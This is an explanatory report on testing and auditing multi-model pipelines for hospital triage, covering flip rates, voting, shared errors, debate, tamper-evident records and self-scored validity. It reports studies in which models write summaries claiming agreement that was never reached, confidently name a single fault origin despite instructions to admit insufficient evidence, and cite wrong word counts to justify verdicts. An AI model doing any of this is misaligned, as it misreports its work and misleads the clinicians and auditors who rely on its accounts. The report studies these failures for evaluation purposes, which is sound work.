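**The same model can answer identical requests differently.** Hosted services sometimes do this even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to prevent it. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, compared 499 pairs of identical requests at temperature zero and found that two pairs (0.4%) had different urgency levels. The audit uses this rate as a noise floor. If changing the patient's gender alters the urgency level much more often than that, chance is a poor explanation.

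**A single model's decisions can vary with the wording.** *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three models on medical decisions involving conflicting values. The models departed from their usual decisions 3% of the time when a case was repeated word for word and less than 9% of the time when it was reworded, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reversing the ethical meaning of a case changed far more decisions, as it should.

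The hospital's vote compares only different models, so it doesn't show whether Model C would have answered "urgent" on a second attempt or with another prompt.

### Agreement rate, unanimity and flip rate

The agreement rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same letter that match. Unanimity is the share of letters for which all the answers match. When three models split two to one, only one of the three pairs matches, so if at least two models always agree,

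agreement rate = share of unanimous letters + (share of split letters ÷ 3).

If the hospital's models are unanimous on 850 letters and split on 150, unanimity is 85% and the agreement rate is 90%. Some evaluations also report majority coverage, the share of cases in which more than half of the answers match. With three usable answers and two urgency levels, majority coverage is always 100%, so the hospital would learn nothing from it.

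The decision flip rate measures how often a decision changes when somebody repeats the request or alters something about it. Researchers calculate it in different ways. Suppose a model reads one letter ten times and answers "urgent" nine times and "routine" once:

- *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), which compares retrained versions of a model, counts the pairs that disagree. Here that is 9 of 45 pairs, or 20%.
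- *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* counts the runs that differ from the usual answer, which gives 10%.
- Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, a study of telephone triage, count a case as flipped if any of its ten runs differs, which gives 100% for this letter.

The last measure also depends on the number of runs. If each run has a 2% chance of departing from the usual answer, about 4% of letters will flip over two runs, because either run can depart, and 18% will flip over ten runs. A report should therefore state how it defines the flip rate and how many runs it used. It should not present a low flip rate as evidence of accuracy, since one model that Janiszewski and colleagues tested was wrong on every run for 12 of 50 cases.

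### Stable decisions and flagged conflicts

A final decision can be stable even when the answers behind it differ. In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a small model for different roles. One derives an answer directly, one looks for evidence, and one solves the question again and checks the alternatives. Each role revises its answer four times using feedback from its own critic model, without seeing the other roles' work. Software then selects the answer that at least two roles gave, or the direct role's answer if all three differ.

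In tests with five base models on five sets of questions, at least two roles agreed on 96.4% of questions on average, but all three agreed on only 70.3%. The system therefore overruled one role on about a quarter of the questions. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, at least two roles agreed 90.5% of the time, and all three only 46.3%.

Agreement between roles was some evidence that an answer was correct. When a given pair of roles agreed, their answer was right about 82% of the time, compared with 74–75% for each role alone. The 82% includes questions on which the third role also agreed, so the figure for two-to-one splits alone is probably lower.

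The hospital's software could keep the majority answer and still show the doctor that the vote was two to one. Disagreement is harder to show when a model summarises a discussion in prose, because the model may report an agreement that nobody reached. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, simulated a crisis committee with conflicting data and had a model write the committee's joint recommendation. A second model checked each sentence against the record of the debate. In debates with severe conflict, the record supported only 29% of the sentences in the first drafts.

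Their software allows up to three attempts. If the record still supports fewer than 95% of the sentences, the software publishes a list of the unresolved claims instead. In a study with 33 participants, most found the invented compromise more fluent, but for a debate that had ended in deadlock, they trusted the report of disagreement more (3.27 against 2.45 out of 5). However, the check is a crude detector of conflict, since it rejected 75% of the recommendations after severe conflict and 60% after mild conflict.

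### The procedure in "Anchor and Check"

In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) sets out a way of reconciling answers that refers every conflict to a person. It works like this:

1. Choose the main model, the field to compare and the rule for comparing it.
2. Get the main model's answer at temperature zero. This answer is the anchor.
3. Get one or two more answers, called checks, by a different route. A check can come from the same model with another prompt or from a model of another family.
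4. Test whether each answer is valid, meaning that it parses and has the chosen field with the right type of value.
5. Compare each valid check with the anchor and assign one of the five outcomes below.
6. Store the answers, the outcome and the action taken.

| Answers | Outcome | Value recorded | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valid, and every check matches the anchor | Agree | The anchor's | Act on it |
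| Anchor valid, and at least one valid check differs | Disagree | The anchor's | Refer to a person |
| Anchor valid, at least one check invalid, and no valid check differs | Single fallback | The anchor's | Refer to a person |
| Anchor invalid, and at least one check valid | Single fallback, flagged | The first valid check's | Refer to a person |
| None valid | Invalid | None | Refer to a person |

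If Model A supplied the anchor, the letter about trouble swallowing would be marked "Disagree", the record would contain "urgent", and the letter would go to the nurse. If Model C supplied the anchor, the record would contain "routine", but the letter would still go to the nurse. Because the procedure compares only the chosen field, if Model C had answered "urgent" and quoted the sentence about heartburn, the outcome would have been "Agree" even though the models relied on different evidence.

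The comparison is ordinary code with no randomness. The record includes every raw answer, the model, prompt and settings that produced it, the values the software extracted, and the version of the comparison rule. Anyone who runs the code on these stored answers will get the same outcome, though asking the models again may change it. When Chejarla repeated the requests in 9,600 cases, the anchor changed in 7.7% and the decision whether to act changed in 5.2%.

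Chejarla tested the procedure with eight models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The anchor answers were wrong in 23.6% of cases. With two checks, one from another prompt and one from another model, the procedure acted on 70.1% of the answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong. It therefore acted on 16% of all the wrong answers. About a third of the answers it referred to a person were right and would not have needed review.

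When the anchor was wrong, how often a check repeated the same wrong answer depended on the source of the check. Another sample from the same model at a higher temperature repeated it in 41–77% of cases, depending on the set of questions. The same model with another prompt did so in 27–55% of cases, and a model from another family in 19–44%. Running Model C again would therefore be a weak test of whether the heartburn had led it to a wrong answer.

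### How it compares with majority voting

A majority vote over the same three answers was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the anchor, so voting is slightly better if a pipeline has to answer every question itself. Its weakness is that it accepts split decisions. In 14.5% of cases, one check agreed with the anchor and the other did not, and the majority answer was wrong in 45% of these. This error rate may differ for triage letters, but the hospital's software treats a two-to-one vote just like a unanimous one.

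If 150 of the 1,000 letters are split and the nurse needs five minutes for each, referring them all would add 12.5 hours of reading. The hospital could reduce this by referring only the letters with a "routine" majority, since the others already go into the urgent queue. Clegg and colleagues similarly send cases with low agreement to a person.

### Errors that all the models share

Neither voting nor referring split letters helps when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose each of the hospital's three models misjudges 10% of the letters. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three models are wrong:

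3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose half of each model's errors have a common cause, so all three models misjudge the same 5% of letters. To keep each model's total at 10%, its separate errors must affect r = (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 5.26% of the remaining letters. The majority error is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (3r²(1 − r) + r³) = 0.058, or 5.8%.

| Per 1,000 letters (rounded) | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
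|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 729 | 808 |
| Split, majority right | 243 | 135 |
| Split, majority wrong | 27 | 7 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 1 | 50 |

A nurse who read every split letter could catch 27 of the 28 majority errors if the models' errors were independent, but only about 7 of 58 if the errors were shared. The models with shared errors also look better to an evaluator who has no ground truth, because they are unanimous on 86% of letters instead of 73%.

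*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study replicated agents. Three models read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for nine substances, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 runs and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30. Software kept each code that a majority of the models reported.

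The vote masked 36 of these 37 failures. Its only failure came from its fallback rule. After a server error removed Gemini's answer, the two remaining models had to agree on every code, and one of them had left a code out. The vote also did no better than GPT-5-mini alone, which never failed, so Tunctürk and colleagues advise comparing a group of models with its best member instead of its average member.

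The study is weak evidence about whether the models' errors are correlated, as the paper acknowledges. Gemini and Qwen never failed together, though independent errors should have produced about three runs in which both failed. This could suggest that their errors were complementary, but all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three, out of seven substances with several hazard codes. If the substances had been drawn at random, the chance of no overlap would have been 4 in 7.

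### How much real models' errors overlap

Larger tests have found considerable overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. By the same formula, the hospital's three models with half their errors shared (φ = 0.47) are worth about 1.5 votes.

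Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, but even the lower end of its 95% interval is 3.0%. An evaluator with ground truth should therefore count directly how often all the models are wrong, since no vote can be right in those cases.

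Using models from different developers can reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though on one the reduction was only 0.18 per 100 questions. On the benchmark with the largest reduction, they also gave fewer right majority answers and left more questions without a majority answer.

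Diversity can't make up for much lower accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the correlation is 0.26 but the second model is wrong 15% of the time, the rate is 4.3%. A vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

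Evaluators can detect some shared errors without ground truth. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The hospital could ask each model separately whether a letter is urgent and whether it is routine. This catches only contradictions, though. If the heartburn had misled all three models, they would probably have answered "no" to urgent and "yes" to routine, and the test would have missed their error.

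### Debate between models

Another way to settle a disagreement is to show the models each other's answers and let them revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that most of the benefit of this kind of debate comes from voting. It models agents that update their beliefs when they see other answers, and proves that under its assumptions the average belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites this result alongside a proof by other researchers that debate can outperform a vote under different assumptions.

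*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) counts how often debate corrects wrong answers and how often it makes correct answers wrong. In each of 6,925 debates, three copies of one model answered a multiple-choice question and then revised their answers over three rounds. A correct majority became wrong in 253 debates. Keeping every initial majority would have prevented 251 of these errors but also 804 corrections, so debate raised accuracy by about eight percentage points. The benefit varies by model. When GLM-4.6 was tested on 200 questions, debate made six correct answers wrong and corrected five, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

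By these counts, skipping debate is worthwhile only if losing a right answer is more than 3.2 times as bad as failing to gain one (804 ÷ 251). A hospital might judge the losses to be even worse than that if most were urgent letters changed to "routine", so it should count the changes in each direction separately for urgent and routine letters.

Debate also makes agreement weaker evidence, because the models have read each other's answers. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which models play medical specialists and discuss a case. An automated auditor checked 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure. In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. The final answer relied on the authority of an agent's assigned role in 28.8% of cases, and a wrong consensus overrode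 a correct minority view in 5.1%.

These figures are approximate because the auditor made mistakes. Medical experts rejected 48 (24%) of 200 failures it had reported and found six failures among 200 instances it had passed. Repeating an initial view is also not necessarily harmful, since the view may be right. The clearest evidence of harm comes from cases where a minority had the correct answer but was overruled during the discussion.

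*SEPAL* avoids this risk by keeping the roles' discussions private until the vote. But Ren and colleagues did not test the same system with shared discussions, so their results don't show how much the privacy helped.

### Whether disagreement means error or ambiguity

A split vote may mean that a model has made a mistake or that the letter has more than one defensible answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed most on texts that people had also disagreed on. In the studies where people agreed relatively well overall, the models matched an additional person's label about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones.

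*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) argues that evaluators often mistake ambiguity for error. It studies content moderation at Reddit, where both authors work. In one sample, a model and the human moderators disagreed on 6,760 decisions. A second model judged the first model's decision defensible under the written rules in 80.6% of these cases. It judged 87.3% of all decisions in the sample defensible, so the rate for disagreements was not unusually high.

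Their better evidence comes from having a model audit the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of a community's rules, from brief to detailed. As the rules became more detailed, the share of decisions for which they could also support the opposite choice fell by 10.8 percentage points. Because the decisions were the same each time, the difference came from the rules the model received.

Both explanations can be true of different letters. The letter about trouble swallowing is unambiguous, because the panel had a clear reason for calling it urgent and Model C overlooked that reason. Another letter might mention weight loss without saying how much or over what period, so two consultants might reasonably disagree about it. A nurse should see both letters, but the hospital should respond differently afterwards. It could give the models a better prompt in the first case, and write a clearer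 triage rule or ask the family doctor for more information in the second.

Unanimous answers can mislead for the same reason. If consultants are divided over a letter but all three models answer "routine", the models' agreement hides real doubt. The panel's record should therefore include each consultant's verdict as well as the final one.

### What to vary in a test

To find out where disagreement comes from, an evaluator can change one thing at a time and keep the rest the same.

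| Possible source | What to vary | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing: send the same request ten times | Flip rate, as a noise floor |
| Wording | The phrasing of the prompt or letter, with the same medical facts | Flip rate above the noise floor |
| Differences between models | The model | Unanimity and, with ground truth, how often all are wrong |
| A common cause | One suspected cause, such as the position of the heartburn history | Whether all the models change their answers together |
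| Ambiguity | The detail of the triage rules, and the consultant who reads the letter | Whether models disagree less with clearer rules, and whether consultants disagree on the same letters |
| The method of reconciliation | Voting, referral of split letters or debate, starting from the same stored answers | Urgent letters missed and letters referred |

The evaluator should also rerun the whole pipeline, because a model's answer can change without affecting the final urgency level. But if the vote on a letter was two to one, a change in one model's answer can move the letter to the other queue.

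At least one test should change a fact that ought to change the answer, such as removing the trouble swallowing and the weight loss from the letter. The program that labels every letter "routine" has a flip rate of zero in all the other tests, but it would fail this one.

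## Whether a decision can be reconstructed from its records

Tests for disagreement need a running pipeline, but someone who investigates a complaint a year later may have only the records, because the hospital could have changed the models, the prompt and the voting rule. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can reconstruct and check a decision using only these records. The table shows what the hospital could store about the letter from the man with trouble swallowing.

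| Field | Entry for this letter | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Both scanned pages, and the text that the models received | What did the models read? |
| Versions | Model names, settings, and the versions of the prompt, schema and software | What produced the answers? |
| Raw replies | The three replies exactly as they arrived | What did each model answer? |
| Checks and repairs | Models A and C passed; Model B passed after the software inserted a comma | Did the software change an answer? |
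| Sources | The position of each quoted passage in the letter | Is the passage really there? |
| Decision | Two votes for "urgent", one for "routine", majority rule | How did three answers become one? |
| Route | Urgent queue at 09:14, no fallback, Dr Lee opened the letter at 11:30 | What happened next, and who was responsible? |
| Fingerprint | A code computed from this record and the one before it | Has anyone altered the record since? |

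### Five properties to test

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide auditability into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether the system followed its rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For a pipeline with fixed stages, an evaluator can test five narrower properties:

1. The record is complete.
2. It identifies every version.
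3. The stored replies lead to the same decision when the software processes them again.
4. Each claim points to its source.
5. An auditor can detect later alterations.

One missing field can make the first property fail. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant step of the record, nobody can tell from the record whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the system logs. For example, the hospital's software must never fix the syntax of a reply that reached the length limit. If the record doesn't include whether Model B's reply reached the limit, an auditor can't tell whether the software broke the rule by inserting the comma. An evaluator can list the pipeline's rules and report the share for which compliance can be determined from the record.

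Missing steps are harder to notice than missing fields. A record without a repair looks the same whether the software made no repair or failed to log one, so the software should write "no repair needed" when it makes none. Comparing the record with a second log can also reveal gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes logging inside an agent's software from logging at its boundary, such as the gateway that requests pass through. If the hospital's gateway counted 3,140 requests to the models and the traces contain 3,120, 20 requests are missing from the traces.

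Version labels can be unreliable too. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) excluded GLM-5.2 from its experiments because the identity the model returned varied between requests. The hospital should therefore store both the model name it requested and the name the service returned. It also needs a history of changes made between runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a common log for fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring.

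*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph that links each claim in an agent's work to the actions, files and checks that support it. The hospital needs much less than this, because a program can test each stored position by looking it up in the letter.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each hash also covers the previous one:

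hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ).

If somebody changes "routine" to "urgent" in an old record in a hash chain after a complaint, the recomputed hash will no longer match the stored one. Nian and colleagues rank hash chains above logs that only accept additions and below digital signatures. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every hash or delete the newest records, so the hospital should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. In one test in *Auditable Agents*, checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave this protection out. A hash can't show that a record was accurate when the software wrote it.

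### Replaying stored replies and re-running the models

To replay a decision, an auditor runs the stored replies through the stored version of the software, which checks, repairs and counts them again. The replay calls no model, so the result should be the same every time, as it is in Chejarla's *Anchor and Check*. If replaying the 1,000 letters changes even one letter's urgency level, the record lacks something that affected the decision, or someone has altered it.

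Re-running a decision means sending the letter to the models again, and a different answer doesn't show that the record is wrong. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even with settings chosen to remove randomness. In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents attempted 161 general office tasks three times each at temperature zero. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% of the tasks at least once but only 70.8% all three times, so it had mixed results on about one task in ten.

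A replay shows how the software turned these replies into a decision. It repeats any mistake in the code, so an identical result is no evidence that the decision was right. A replay can also be used to try out changes without sending new requests. For example, the hospital could count how many letters would move to the urgent queue if a single "urgent" vote were enough.

### A test with planted faults

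An evaluator can test the records as a whole by planting faults and asking outsiders to find them:

1. Process 60 letters in a copy of the pipeline, with a planted fault in 40 of them.
2. Give only the records to auditors who did not build the pipeline.
3. For each record, ask whether there is a fault, where it began and which entry reveals it. Accept "the record cannot settle this" as an answer.
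4. Stop after 30 minutes per record.
5. Report the share of faults detected, the share located, the false alarms among the 20 clean records, and the median time. Count every fault that an auditor fails to locate as 30 minutes.

| Planted fault | Entry that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Remove the second page before scanning | Input: the scan ends at "page 1 of 2" |
| Give Model C last month's prompt | Versions |
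| Change Model B's "urgent" to "routine" before the vote | Raw replies, which no longer match the vote |
| Write "routine" in a field that a model left empty | Raw replies, and checks and repairs |
| Change the final urgency level a week later | Fingerprint |

The pipeline itself would not notice the third fault, but an auditor can find it by comparing two entries.

Suppose the auditors detect 36 of the 40 faults but locate only 22. The location rate is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 69%. Reporting the median time to locate only those 22 faults would make the records seem easier to use than they are, because it leaves out the 18 faults the auditors didn't locate.

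Detection and location rates need separate reporting because detecting a fault takes much less information than locating it. Zhu and Pu created 216 runs in which one component of an agent system chose a reference to the wrong database record, and the error took effect only some steps later. Given full records, five language models detected almost every failure and located its origin in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. When Zhu and Pu reduced the records to general fields such as event type, tool and status, in line with two common logging standards, detection remained almost perfect, but no model located the origin in more than 0.5% of cases.

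Removing only the references that the components had chosen reduced the location rate to zero for all five models. This is partly because the experiment used pairs of faults whose records became identical without those references, so even a perfect investigator could only have guessed between two origins.

When a detailed record fitted two origins equally well, the investigating models were instructed to answer that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and two other models in all of them. No model did so with sparse records. The hospital's test should therefore include some faults that auditors cannot tell apart using the records, to check whether they say so.

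Failures that nobody planted are harder to trace. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable. An investigating agent found that step in 30% of runs when it had the full records, and in 17% when it saw only the agents' outputs. Letting it re-run parts of the system to test its guesses raised the rate to 33%. The agent was also given the correct answer to each task, and without it the rate with full records fell to 26%. The experts' first judgements sometimes differed from one another, so some of the agent's answers that were marked wrong may be defensible.

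The layout of a record matters as well as its contents. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read logs of runs that had failed at the fifth step or later. It identified the exact step where the run failed in 10.8% of cases from the raw log, and in 40.5% when software had reorganised the log as a graph. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to blame the earliest failure that the trace can support, because the same trace may fit several explanations. The hospital's pipeline has only a few fixed stages, so its faults should be easier to locate than faults in such agents.

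### Language models as auditors

A hospital can't have people read thousands of records, so it might use a language model to audit them. Ye and colleagues tested a model in this role. Some of their tasks prohibit actions such as emailing an unauthorised recipient, and ordinary code searches the recorded actions for breaches. In over 2,000 runs, the judging model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the code found (44%). It also missed 15 of 118 robustness problems (13%), which concern recovery from tool errors.

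This judge saw the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading rules, although Ye and colleagues describe it as "trajectory-opaque". It lacked only the server logs and a snapshot of the final state. When the researchers added the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean cases. Its main weakness was therefore in applying the rules. Human reviewers, who did not know which method had flagged a case, agreed with the code on all 12 violations. In a larger sample covering 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations (39%).

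A model can also repeat the same verdict while giving different reasons for it. Shergadwala had four older models judge 320 texts, such as staff performance reviews, up to 90 times each at temperature zero. On average, a judge repeated its verdict on a question more than 99% of the time. One question was whether a review had at most 200 words, and the judges had to justify their answers. The word count that a judge cited most often for a given review appeared in only 19% of its runs. For a second kind of text, the figure was 30%.

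A text has only one word count under any given definition, so most of the cited counts must have been wrong, even if the verdicts were right. An auditor who read a single run would have seen a definite number and no sign of a problem. The evidence of error is weaker for questions of style. Judges often cited different words to show that a text was "action-oriented", but several of those words could be good examples. Shergadwala recommends leaving counting, format checks and exact matches to code, and the results from *Claw-Eval* support this.

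### Formal checks in rail signalling

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how engineers at the French company CLEARSY apply this division to track data for the European Train Control System. The system uses this data to supervise trains, so a wrong distance or speed limit could endanger a train. Claude drafted rules in a mathematical language, such as one requiring two transmitters in the same group to be at least five metres apart. A program called a solver tests the data against each rule, and an engineer reviews both the rule and the result.

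The engineers applied 42 rules to a dataset with planted errors. The data passed 28 rules and failed seven, and each failure matched a planted error. The remaining seven rules returned "NONE" because the dataset contained nothing they applied to. Without this third verdict in the record, a reader could mistake a rule that checked nothing for one that the data had passed.

The project is still at an early stage. The engineers can check 43 of the 147 rules in the official specifications with their data and have written 22, so errors that only the unwritten rules cover would get through. A log pairing each of Claude's proposals with the checker's verdict is planned but does not yet exist, so an outsider can't count how many proposals the checks rejected. The paper documents one rejection in detail, in which the railway simulator refused to load a file that Claude had written. The file lacked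 two required fingerprints, so this case shows that the simulator enforces its file format, but not that it would stop dangerous track data, for which the planted errors are better evidence.

### Audit mechanisms in clinical studies

*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of medical systems that combine language models with explicit rules or structured medical knowledge, and found that 12 reported an explicit audit mechanism. These mechanisms differ greatly in what an auditor can check. A full logical proof lets an auditor verify each step from the facts to the conclusion, whereas a citation only identifies the evidence that supposedly supports the conclusion.

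The figure of 12 is based on what the studies reported, so it doesn't show that an outsider could reconstruct a decision. Only three of the 21 studies made both their code and data available, mainly because of restrictions on patient information. A hospital with the same restrictions could still let an approved auditor replay decisions on site. The review rates all 21 studies at high risk of bias in its text, but only six in its table.

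### When a tidy record hides a poor decision

Good records may make bad decisions look good. Model C's entry looks as tidy as Model A's, but its answer is wrong. Even Model A's entry doesn't establish why the model answered "urgent". The model generated the supporting passage as part of its reply, and might have given the same answer without relying on it.

A detailed record can let researchers replay a decision without explaining what caused the outcome. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models played the party game Werewolf in groups of nine, with three secret werewolves in each group. Separate software estimated each player's hidden role and gave the estimates to the agents. Across 200 game set-ups, the werewolves' opponents won 39% of games with the estimates and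 20.5% without them. The agents' actions matched what the estimates suggested only about 21% of the time, so acting on the estimates may not explain the improvement. The opponents also gained more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the opponents received them. Gao and colleagues can replay every game but still regard the cause of the improvement as unresolved.

Records can show that a stated reason is wrong, for example when a quotation isn't in the letter or a word count is incorrect, but they can't show that the reason produced the answer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) therefore treats an agent's account of its reasons as a claim to test, and advises having human reviewers check the original records instead of a model's summary. The hospital could label the quoted passage "reason given by the model". To find out whether the heartburn history influenced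 Model C, it would need new runs, perhaps ten with that sentence in the letter and ten without it. If "routine" answers fell from nine to one when the sentence was removed, the sentence very probably influenced the model, whichever passage the model quoted.

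## Whether well-formed, stable output is also correct

A pipeline can do well on all five questions and still put an urgent letter in the routine queue, as it would if the history of heartburn had misled all three models. How much this matters depends on how often well-formed, stable output is wrong, and evaluators can measure that only if they know the right answers.

The three models' replies about the man with trouble swallowing fill three cells of a table that separates format from correctness:

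| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid output** | Model A: intact JSON, "urgent" | Model C: intact JSON, "routine" |
| **Invalid output** | Model B: missing comma, "urgent" | A reply with a missing comma and "routine" |

Validity doesn't establish whether an answer is right. Model C's reply was valid but wrong, while Model B's was right even though it was invalid. The software can use only valid outputs, but someone still has to find out how many of them are wrong.

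### Valid output with wrong values

Singh and colleagues compared each value in the models' JSON with a reference answer. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema almost every time, but only 82.5% of its values were right and only 48.6% of its outputs had no mistakes. On the meeting transcripts, the two models with the highest validity rate (99.1%) got 19.7% and 15.2% of the values right. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the most values right, 23.7%, even though only 86.0% of its outputs were valid and each invalid one scored zero.

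The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong if the reference was "American", and to reject a correct list in a different order, so the true error rates are lower than the measured ones. Other mistakes were real, such as when participants in a meeting discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35 and a model wrote "25 to 35". When the provider enforced the schema, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In *ExtractBench* (2026), enforcement sometimes made the extracted values less accurate even when the output was valid.

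### Degraded evidence in a three-stage pipeline

In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman tests whether a pipeline's output stays valid when the evidence it receives gets worse. The pipeline uses GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model was probably the most capable one with downloadable weights when it appeared in June 2026.

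Rahman took 60 cases based on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator and prepared four versions of the evidence for each: clean, compressed with a loss of detail, incomplete, and conflicting. For each version, the model first made a decision, then audited the case for signs of degraded evidence, and finally tried to recover in an escalation stage. This took 60 × 4 × 3 = 720 requests, seven of which failed for technical reasons and left no result to analyse.

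A valid output counted as a "stage success" if it also had a positive value in a field called "validity_judgment". Rahman then calculated the

divergence = change in validity − change in stage success,

where each change runs from clean to degraded evidence for the same cases. For decisions based on compressed evidence, validity rose by 0.339 and stage success fell by 0.508, so the divergence was 0.339 − (−0.508) = 0.847. Validity rose and success fell in all nine comparisons. The three rises with incomplete evidence could be due to chance, because their 95% intervals include zero.

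| Evidence | Valid decisions | Valid audits | Valid escalations | Valid outputs that counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 of 59 | 30 of 58 | 25 of 60 | All 85 |
| Compressed | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 43 of 60 | None of 142 |
| Incomplete | 35 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 32 of 60 | None of 108 |
| Conflicting | 46 of 58 | 52 of 59 | 37 of 59 | None of 135 |

On degraded evidence, the audit stage flagged a problem in all 141 of its valid outputs, but the escalation stage recovered in none of its 112.

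### A score that the model gave itself

The last column of the table is all or nothing, and this makes the divergence uninformative. Let V₀ be the validity rate with clean evidence and V₁ the rate with degraded evidence. Stage success is then V₀ with clean evidence and 0 with degraded evidence, so the divergence is

(V₁ − V₀) − (0 − V₀) = V₁.

The 0.847 is simply the share of decisions on compressed evidence that parsed, 50 of the 59 that had a clean counterpart.

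Success was all or nothing because it depended on a field that the model filled in itself. Nobody compared the decisions with correct answers. A negative judgement may be the best response to damaged evidence. If the second page of a referral letter is missing, the hospital would want a model to report that it cannot judge the case, but this scoring rule would count that as a failure. A second field, on whether the evidence was adequate, changed in almost the same way, but the model filled that in too. Rahman acknowledges this and calls for independent experts to check the fields.

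The clean evidence also makes a poor baseline because the rate of valid output was low enough to leave plenty of room for a rise. About half of the outputs failed to parse, and all three stages produced valid output for only 17 of the 60 clean cases. Rahman does not claim that worse evidence improves formatting in general. The rate may have risen because shorter evidence leaves the model less to fit into the required structure, but the experiment did not test this and was run only once.

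The validity rates are the most useful result, and they do not depend on the model's opinion of its work. They rose clearly with compressed and conflicting evidence, so staff who monitored only the validity rate would have seen an improvement while the evidence was getting worse. The audit result also has an outside reference, since Rahman knew which evidence was damaged. But perfect detection could also occur if the layout of the files revealed the damage, and outsiders cannot rule that out because the prompts and replies are not public. The lack of recovery is unsurprising if the escalation stage had no way to obtain the missing facts, unlike the hospital's nurse, who can go back to the original letter.

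### Stable answers to urgent cases

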